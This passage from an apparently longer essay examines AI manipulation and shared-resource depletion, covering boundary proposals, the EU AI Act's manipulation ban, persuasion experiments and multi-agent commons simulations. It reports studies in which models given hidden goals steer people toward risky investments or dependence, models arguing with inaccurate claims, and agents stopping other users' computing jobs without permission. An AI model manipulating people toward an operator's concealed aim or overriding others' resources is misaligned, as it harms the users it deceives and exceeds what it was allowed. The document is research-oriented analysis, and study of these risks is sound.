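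To test for incentives, the checker draws a causal diagram with arrows from the AI's decisions to the things they affect, then looks for a path that reaches the AI's reward through the person's state of mind. For the loan, the path runs from the facts the AI chooses, through what the borrower believes, to the sale. This diagram is fairly easy to draw for a simple sales system. But an AI that learned to imitate manipulative text from the internet may manipulate people without any such path, so the checker also has to look at the training data.

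Intent is perhaps the most useful criterion for a boundary-respecting AI, because a checker can investigate it without deciding what is good for the borrower. Carroll and colleagues suggest watching whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over a person. A developer could give the sales AI a simulated customer who cares only about the total cost. If the AI switches from talking about monthly payments to talking about how fast the money arrives, it is choosing facts for their effect. An honest adviser also adapts to the customer, so the developer would have to check whether the AI ever volunteers a fact that loses the sale.

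Judging harm again requires a baseline. The AI cost the borrower €2,400 if her alternative was the bank, but it may have helped her if her alternative was a loan shark. For beliefs and preferences, some researchers try to estimate how people would have changed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues object that this only hides the value judgement. For example, people might have become more politically polarised without a recommender system, and it isn't clear why that should be the standard.

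### Why not forbid all influence?

Given these difficulties, one could count all intentional influence as manipulation and forbid it. Some researchers have proposed this definition, and davidad has suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people, which would have a similar effect. Carroll and colleagues reply that nearly any AI in contact with people will influence them, and that many are useful only because they do. For example, a system that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people also pay to be persuaded, for instance when they want help losing weight.

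Critch's more basic reason to reject a ban is that letting others change your preferences helps people cooperate, because two people who want the same things get along more easily. He also thinks it makes you profoundly vulnerable, and describes it as a way of opening a boundary. People pass preferences and moral judgements to one another all the time, and Critch thinks this helps hold a society together. A person whom nobody could influence would be hard to live with, for much the same reason that an AI whose goals nobody could correct would be dangerous.

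This fits awkwardly with Critch's own formula, which assigns 0 bits to a conversation that changes what somebody wants, even though his prose says such a conversation opens a boundary. He hopes to learn from embryos when such an opening is acceptable, since their cells build a body by opening and closing channels to their neighbours. But the cells of an embryo, unlike a lender and a borrower, share nearly all their genes and have little reason to exploit one another.

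### The European rule

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under further conditions. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, treats the main conditions as cumulative, so a technique alone or a harm alone isn't enough.

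The ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, because an effect is sufficient, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The word "purposefully" still leaves room for argument about a system that learned a technique in training. An AI's intention is hard to prove, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing one from the intentions of its designers or users, the product's purpose or the AI's foreseeable effects. Foreseeability may only test whether someone could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence, rather than whether there was any intention.

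The loan meets some of these conditions. The borrower would otherwise have gone to her bank, and Recital 29 of the Act says significant harm can include damage to financial interests. A court might not consider €2,400 significant for one person. If 100,000 people took the same loan, they would lose €240 million in total. The article does mention harm to groups, but it isn't clear that a regulator may add up small losses in this way. It is harder to decide whether three true sentences amount to a manipulative technique, because the legal question involves the same disagreement that divides philosophers.

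The prosecutor's test would probably be lawful under this article if an AI designed it. The article covers harm to people other than the one the AI influences, so harm to the innocent defendants would count. But the judge knows how the test works and draws the correct conclusion from it, so it is hard to argue that the test impairs her ability to make an informed decision.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the Act's other obligations but rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the law also banned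 AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. An AI that manipulates the woman into taking the loan is therefore already illegal if it meets every condition of Article 5(1)(a), but the detailed requirements for an AI that assesses her creditworthiness have been postponed to December 2027.

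## What experiments on AI persuasion have found

Researchers have measured how much an AI can change people's opinions through conversation alone. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chat with a language model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A control group gives the same ratings but has no persuasive chat. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the difference between the groups' final ratings shows the conversation's effect.

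### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. The persuasive chats lasted nine minutes on average. Across all the versions tested, people ended up about 9.4 points closer to the model's position than the control group. The researchers estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed with it at the start by 26.5 points.

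Part of the effect comes from the conversation itself. A chat moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Skilled humans no longer seem to have an advantage over AI, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

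Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The 2,306 participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). After three rounds of messages, support for the model's candidate had risen by 2 to 3 points out of 100. David Rand, one of the experimenters, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

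The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, which held national elections in 2025. Canadians who talked with a model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked with a model supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. That gap combines the effects of two models arguing for opposite sides. Compared with people's answers before the chat, the pro-Carney model raised his support by 5.0 points. In Poland, the gap between the groups was 9.5 points for one candidate and about 6 for the other. The largest shift was in Massachusetts, where a chat about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by more than 10 points out of 100, perhaps because few voters had a settled view on it.

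### How much is left after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third remained, but the evidence for that estimate is weaker than it sounds.

The researchers checked whether the people whose ratings had moved most during the chat were still furthest from their starting point at the follow-up. This measures how lasting people's changes were, but it can't fully separate the changes the AI caused from the rest. Directly comparing the two randomly assigned groups isolates the AI's effect better. That comparison gave a similar estimate, with 26% of the effect on candidate preference remaining, but fewer people took part in the follow-up and the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect did remain on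 one question about voting, where people who had talked with the pro-Harris model were 3.0 points more likely to say they would vote for her. The matching figure for Trump was almost exactly zero.

A third is still a reasonable guess for how much of the effect remains after a month, because the British result is close to that. But these effects come from a single short conversation, and an AI that talks to the same people every week could renew them.

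### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models tend to be more persuasive, but post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, can matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training.

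Small organisations can also train models to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the second model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points on average to models that large companies had already trained heavily.

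Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than either. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. In Canada, Lin and colleagues similarly found that telling the model supporting Poilievre not to use facts reduced the rise in his support from 7.2 points to 2.5. On these figures, the AI that spends a month choosing the right facts and tone for every resident of a town would gain more by giving each of them more facts.

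Models made more mistakes when they made more claims. When told to use information, a newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

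However, false claims don't seem to make an AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. The errors made under the ordinary instruction look more like a by-product of asking for many facts at once. A boundary specification that banned false statements might therefore make an AI somewhat less persuasive, because it would have fewer things to say, but most of its persuasive effect would probably remain.

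### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also get people to act, since a rating on a scale doesn't commit them to anything. In two studies with 14,779 UK adults, models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button. The control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, so talking to an AI can't by itself explain the results.

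The persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. It also increased donations to the organisation behind the petition, though only by 8 pence per person in the first study.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Across eight persuasion strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Both figures rest on few data points, and all eight strategies had similar effects on signatures (16.2 to 23.7 points), so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

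Two other results support the distinction between changing opinions and prompting action. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting them to sign the petition. Opinions also shifted mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did.

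An AI trying to get a town to approve a data centre might succeed by persuading quiet supporters to vote, without changing anybody's mind about the data centre. Comparing people's beliefs before and after they talked to the AI would reveal little, because the supporters' beliefs would be the same.

### Why counting manipulative phrases is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues studied an AI model's tactics as well as its results. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, investments and health supplements in the UK, the US and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to put more money into the riskier of two funds. One group talked with a model given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive, and another talked with a model explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. The comparison group read cards that argued for one side, so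 it was also exposed to some persuasion.

The table gives the percentage of people in each group who changed sides and the percentage who put up money. "Changed sides" covers only people who started out on the opposite side from the model or the cards. "Put up money" means giving up or risking part of a bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of a supplement.

| Subject and result | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
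|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: put up money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investments: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investments: put up money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health supplements: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health supplements: put up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. The health cards were written as customer reviews, which people may have found unusually convincing, and participants rated the health chatbot as repetitive and less knowledgeable. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. Developers therefore can't assume that results from one topic and country hold for another.

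In the public policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to be manipulative and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. But the share of people who changed sides was only slightly higher with the instructions, at 49% compared with 46%, a difference that could easily be chance.

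People who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while people who heard it blame another group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The automatic judge that counted these cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones, so miscounting may partly explain the weak connection between cues and persuasion. Manipulative instructions did sometimes work. On health supplements, they raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%.

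A separate experiment on everyday advice supports the main finding. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o about subjects such as loneliness, investing or data privacy. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that served its owner, such as making a lonely person more dependent on it. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but this accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation between people.

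These findings suggest that a list of forbidden phrases is unlikely to repair a boundary specification. Every effect in these experiments came through ordinary conversation, which Critch's formula and davidad's prediction-error test are both designed to allow. A phrase filter could still stop an AI from frightening or shaming people, which is worth doing whether or not those tactics work, but it would not reliably identify the conversations that change people's beliefs.

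The model's goal may be more informative. On public policy and investments, giving the model a hidden goal accounted for most of the difference from the cards. Shen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), in which models with hidden aims steered people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Hidden incentives alone were nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. A checker could therefore begin by reading the goal the operator gave the model. This would not help with a goal the model picked up in training, since nobody would have written it down.

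### Do people learn to ignore bad advice?

People may not need a checker if they stop listening to an AI that keeps misleading them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using puzzles in physics, probability and logic that had one correct answer. People answered the puzzles, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for a particular answer. The AI had been right in every earlier discussion with some people and wrong in every earlier discussion with others.

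When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% for the AI that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong, though Jones and colleagues count the two as equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Of the persuaders' tactics, flattery was the most strongly associated with success.

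The puzzles were so hard that students got only 47% right in a preliminary test with two options per question, so people had little reason to defend their first answer. They would probably hold on to a political opinion more firmly. But many real decisions resemble the condition without feedback. The woman who took the seven-year loan may never compare its total cost with her bank's offer, and a voter can't find out how the other candidate would have governed.

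### Outside the paid survey

The main reason to doubt that these effects matter in practice is that the researchers paid participants for their attention. Few people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a political chatbot, and the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the ones people are least likely to finish. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck. If a campaign's chatbot raised support for its candidate by 5 percentage points among its users, but only 2% of voters used it, the candidate would gain 0.1 points overall. If a third of that effect lasted a month, about 0.03 points would remain.

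Voters also hear from the other side, as Vargiu and Nai point out, and they can close the chat window whenever they like. A chatbot isn't always more persuasive than older methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no distinguishable difference between the effects of conversations about immigration with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and those of a video of a human advocate. A campaign can show a video to far more people than it can persuade to chat.

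The actions in these studies were also low-stakes. Signing a petition takes a minute and perhaps leads to some unwanted email, and in the health studies hardly any additional people gave up part of a bonus to try a supplement. Hackenburg, Hewitt and their colleagues say their results may not apply to higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated. None of this evidence shows that an AI could persuade an ordinary person to do something ruinous in seven minutes.

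The argument about attention is strong for a campaign that has to find its own audience, but much weaker for an assistant that people already use every day. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics, and that these exchanges can shift their views. Researchers have measured this ordinary use far less than paid conversations, and the effect per person may well be smaller when nobody has told the model to persuade. But if half of all voters used an assistant that raised one candidate's support among them by one percentage point, the candidate would gain 0.5 points overall, five times as much as from the campaign chatbot.

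## Shared resources that no one owns

Persuasion changes a particular person, whom a better specification could protect. An AI can also do harm by using up a commons, the economists' term for a resource that many people depend on and nobody owns, such as a fish stock, an aquifer or clean air. Every use of a commons may pass a check against each person's boundary, and the resource can still disappear.

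### Ten users and one lake

Suppose ten AI systems fish the same lake for ten different owners. The lake can hold at most 1,000 units of fish, and in each period the stock grows by

growth = 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock / 1,000)

Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed, and slow again when the lake is nearly full. It is fastest at half capacity, where 500 fish produce 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 more. The lake starts at 500. If each system takes 10 units per period, the catch equals the growth and the stock stays where it is. If each takes 12, the total catch is 120, and the stock falls:

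| End of period | Fish left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 480 |
| 4 | 418 |
| 7 | 344 |
| 10 | 241 |
| 12 | 137 |
| 13 | 64 |
| 14 | 0 |

The decline speeds up because a smaller stock grows more slowly. In the fourteenth period the lake contains 88 units, including new growth, and the systems try to take 120. By then each owner has received about 165 units. At 10 per period, each owner would have passed that total in the seventeenth period and could have kept fishing.

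No system has touched another owner's body, boat or catch. Infiltration is 0 bits throughout, as with the aquifer, and davidad's test would almost surely miss the loss too.

Looking at each system's effect on the lake would help less than one might expect. If one system takes two extra units in the first period, the stock drops to 498 instead of staying at 500, and growth in the next period is lower by 0.0016 units. If all ten do it, growth is lower by 0.16 units, a hundred times as much. Measuring the ten effects separately and adding them up would therefore underestimate this loss by a factor of ten.

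Comparing the world with and without one system's actions has a similar weakness. If one system stopped fishing altogether while the other nine kept taking 12, the fish would still run out, but in the twenty-fifth period instead of the fourteenth. This difference is real, but it shrinks as the number of users grows. If one of the several thousand farms that share an aquifer pumped less water, the aquifer would run dry at almost the same time.

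Even the apparently safe limit of 10 units each is fragile. Suppose a bad winter cuts the stock from 500 to 480. Growth then falls to 99.84, slightly less than the ten users' catch of 100, and if they keep fishing at that rate, they will empty the lake in a little over 120 periods. At 9 units each, the stock would rise to about 658 and recover from any shock that left more than about 342 fish. A safe limit therefore depends on how fast the fish breed, how many users there are and how bad the winters get, and nobody can work out any of these from people's boundaries.

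### Why people don't always ruin the lake

The growth formula in the example is a standard one from fisheries biology. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the economics to H. Scott Gordon, who showed in 1954 that users competing freely for a fishery destroy gains they could have kept by coordinating. Garrett Hardin's 1968 article *The Tragedy of the Commons* made the problem famous. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture gets all the profit from it, but everyone shares the loss of grass.

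Elinor Ostrom's work in the following decades showed that ruin is not inevitable. Communities have kept shared resources going by monitoring one another, increasing penalties for repeated offences, and making rules at several levels. They set limits to suit the particular place and punish people who take too much water or too many fish, even if the offender has never entered a neighbour's property.

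### Harm too small to notice

Philosophers have argued about whether an act can be wrong when its own effect is almost nothing. The best-known case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), as retold by Julian Sanchez. In the first version, a thousand torturers each turn a switch that causes a different victim agony. In the second, each torturer turns a dial that slightly increases the current to all thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one dial makes, but together the dials cause the same agony. Parfit thinks the torturers act just as wrongly in the second version as in the first.

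He concluded from cases like this, among other things, that very small or imperceptible effects still count, and that an act may be wrong because of what a group of acts does together, even if that particular act does no harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, connected the question to the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which may have harmed many people too slightly for them to notice.

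In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) later withdrew the claim that we sometimes have to appeal to the effects of what we do together, and argued that the effects of each person's own act are always enough. This view supports checking an AI one act at a time. It seems roughly right for the fishery, where each extra fish caught reduces later growth a little. A sufficiently precise check could count that loss if it looked at the lake and took the other users' catches into account.

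The hard cases are those in which enough people are already causing the harm that one more makes no difference. Petersson writes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit's original argument rested mainly on these cases. Suppose nine fishing fleets are certain to take every fish in a lake this year, whatever the tenth does. The tenth fleet's catch then won't change the outcome for the lake. If the same is true of each of the ten fleets, none of them is at fault when each act is judged by the difference it makes.

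Maybe Parfit's later view can handle this, for example if we consider what each fleet could reasonably have expected the others to do. Davidad's test can't, because it compares what happens with and without one AI. The test has the same problem when someone pours more concrete around a person who is already trapped.

### Pollution and the problem of the single particle

Unlike fishing, air pollution enters people's bodies. People breathe in factory smoke without consenting to it, so a boundary rule ought to address it. Libertarian philosophers, who defend strict rights over one's body and property, have spent decades trying to decide how it should.

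The economist Murray Rothbard, in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), describes law as a set of prohibitions, much like the list davidad hopes to give an AI. Rothbard considered industrial pollution a form of aggression. According to Econlib, he called for outright bans on air pollution, while nearly all other environmental economists would accept some. But a strict ban on aggression makes no exception for small amounts. As *Libertarianism and Pollution* points out, stealing a nickel violates a person's rights just as stealing $100 does, so blowing a little smoke at someone should be forbidden too.

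The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* discusses an objection from David Friedman. If nobody may send anything onto another person's property without permission, then even a single photon or molecule of carbon dioxide is a trespass. Turning on a lamp near a window or breathing out would violate the neighbours' rights. Dividing the air into private plots wouldn't help. Chacksfield (1993) argues that a polluter would have to buy the consent of every owner whose air was affected, which amounts to a total ban on many substances. For example, a bus crossing a city of a million people might need permission from all of them.

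The obvious answer is to allow small amounts, which requires someone to set a limit. Rothbard's 1982 article treats pollution that people can't sense as an invasion only if someone proves both that it does harm and who caused it. This rule allows the lamp and the radio transmitter, but it also tends to excuse a factory whose smoke mixes with the smoke of a thousand others, because a patient with lung disease can't show whose particles made her ill.

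Nozick, whose account of rights as boundaries resembles davidad's proposal, gave pollution about two pages in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He accepted that forbidding all pollution would forbid too much. A society should presumably permit the polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, and one test is whether those who benefit could afford to compensate those who suffer. This policy is sensible, but it weighs costs against benefits, and side constraints were supposed to protect people from such calculations. The blog Natural Rights Libertarian says more directly that the community has to set some uniform rule for power plants, because people disagree about how much pollution is tolerable.

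An AI with a boundary specification would face the same choice. With a limit of zero infiltration, it couldn't run a delivery van. With a positive limit for each source, a thousand vans that each emitted a tenth of the limit would expose people to a hundred times the limit. A limit on each person's total exposure would prevent that, but it wouldn't say which vans have to stop. To choose the number, somebody has to compare people's health with the value of having things delivered, and the location of their skin doesn't settle that. (Quotas and running budgets are among the possible repairs, and they raise the same question of who sets the number.)

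### Can AI agents share a fishery?

None of this would matter much if AI systems restrained themselves as Ostrom's communities do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they do, using a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions apply the same mathematics to a pasture and a polluted river.

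Most of the 15 models failed to sustain the resource. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all 12 months in 53% of its runs, and many models destroyed it in the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a common form of moral reasoning, also made the resource last longer. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents that had been given three months to learn to cooperate, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%.

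Those models are now old, and newer ones often do better when fish are plentiful. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a version where each of five agents needs seven units of fish per round to survive. When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the group needed 35, all five agents survived 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs. This rose to 75.0% when the agents could also write and vote on binding laws, although the improvement could still be chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Results varied widely between models. Without laws, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

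Scarcity was much harder. Rehm let the lake shrink until it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Success fell to 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents did propose laws that would have removed some members from the group, but they voted nearly all of them down. (A reserve of 100 units, which the agents could vote to share out, raised success to 27.5%, mostly without anyone having to leave.)

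The catches in Rehm's runs show why checking agents one at a time doesn't work. A single agent took more than the whole group could safely catch in at most about 1% of cases. But in the two versions with a shrinking lake, the agents' combined catch was too high in more than half of the rounds.

Agents can also behave well for a long time and then fail suddenly. *Theory of Scene* (2026) extended GovSim to 120 rounds to test a method for helping agents coordinate. In some of the runs that collapsed, the agents had harvested almost exactly the sustainable half of the resource each round. Then, in a single round, they divided up all of it, a failure that an average over many rounds would have hidden.

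### Draining a reserve without greed

In the experiment closest to the ten-user lake, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave four copies of a model a shared electricity reserve that refills by the same growth formula as the fish. Each agent manages one household, which has its own battery and some appliances that can be switched off. After using its own supply, each household needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours per round from the reserve, or 11 for all four. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running for as long as possible and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents couldn't communicate.

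When the reserve could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours per round, all three model families sustained it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then slowed the refilling until demand was 1.2 times the fastest possible replacement, the same ratio as when the ten fishing systems take 12 units each. In 29 of 30 runs, the reserve was nearly empty within 24 rounds. This later harmed the agents themselves, who had to take emergency electricity from the public grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run.

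The models could have avoided draining the reserve. A planner acting for all four households would have cut some demand and preserved it. Four purely selfish households would have done the same if each valued the next round's electricity at 95% of this round's. At 90%, the selfish households drained the reserve much as the models did. This suggests that selfishness alone wasn't the cause, although the experiment doesn't show whether the models were impatient, planned poorly or failed to understand how the reserve refills. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the problem for Gemini but not for the GPT or Grok models.

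### One agent each, or one agent for everyone?

A single AI that manages a whole resource can at least see the total use. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how much this matters in 77 scenarios across four settings. In each scenario, several people wanted something from a limited shared supply. Either one agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another.

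In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared budget of AI computing that was too small for all of them. In the second, programmers wanted their corrections added to a shared project before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, as a percentage of the best possible value for the first two settings and as the share of successful bookings for the clinic.

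| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Programming deadline | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Programming deadline | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a meal or trip for a group in which one person had a special request. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Without messages, teams did even worse on the computing budget, reaching 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

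Greed explains little of this. In larger teams sharing the computing budget, many agents never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, an agent often confirmed the order before reading a message about the special request. These results show that agents can waste a shared supply even if each one is only trying to help its own user. Paliskara and colleagues tested contention over fixed budgets and calendars, however, so the results don't directly show what happens to a resource that grows back.

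Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this. It treated other users' jobs much as a boundary-respecting AI should, but its teams still achieved less than half of what its coordinator did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This is only a correlation, and users would not want other assistants cancelling their jobs, but it suggests that respecting boundaries can make a shared budget harder to manage.

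The failures were often easy to repair. Adding a team leader told to maximise the total value helped at every team size, and with four or eight users the team then beat the coordinator. At the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised Opus 5's success from 71% to 95%. But these repairs need someone with authority over all the agents or the platform they use, and ten fishing companies with competing systems may not have anyone like that.

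### Size, power and sameness

Agents that cooperate in a group of four may not cooperate in a much larger one. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies for a shared-resource game, some for users who wanted to benefit the group and some for users who wanted to benefit themselves. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. On a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%), simulated users who played in groups of 4 ended up at 91%. In groups of 64, they ended up at 15%, and about four fifths of them had switched to selfish instructions. Real users also care about brands, convenience and perhaps their neighbours, so the simulation is better evidence of a pressure towards selfish instructions than of a likely outcome.

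Unequal power can have a similar effect. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a game in which four agents draw on a shared pool, and each also earns something from whatever the group leaves in it. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the pool in every run. Borah then let one agent, the "king", act last and take as much of the remainder as it liked. Only GPT-4o still preserved the pool in every run, and four of the six models never did.

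Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents and people received the same traffic warning and chose a road. Groups of only agents averaged about 96 minutes of travel, while mixed groups with 5 to 15 agents averaged 61 to 71 minutes. Similar agents can also leave a resource unused. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents eight jobs to complete. With one model, the groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the agents had identical information, and 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, which gave the copies a reason to choose differently.

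If ten companies fishing the same lake use the same model, their decisions are in effect a single decision by the model's developer about the catch for the whole lake, even though each system appears to decide only for its own boat. Before releasing the model, the developer could test that decision by running ten copies together in a simulated lake, which would be much more informative than testing one.

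### Knowledge, attention and variety

Some commons are digital, such as online encyclopedias. People can exhaust the servers' capacity, volunteers' time and others' willingness to contribute, but reading an article, unlike catching fish, doesn't leave less for everyone else.

AI companies collect training material with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that demand for Wikipedia's content has grown significantly since early 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on its sister site Wikimedia Commons. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs both sites, measured a 50% increase in bandwidth since January 2024 and attributes it largely to bots.

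Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports the Wikimedia Foundation's estimate that bots account for 65% of its most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. On these figures, a bot's page view produces on average about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. People tend to read popular pages, which the foundation stores in data centres near them. Bots also request obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres. Crawlers have also burdened the foundation's bug tracker and the site where its programmers review code.

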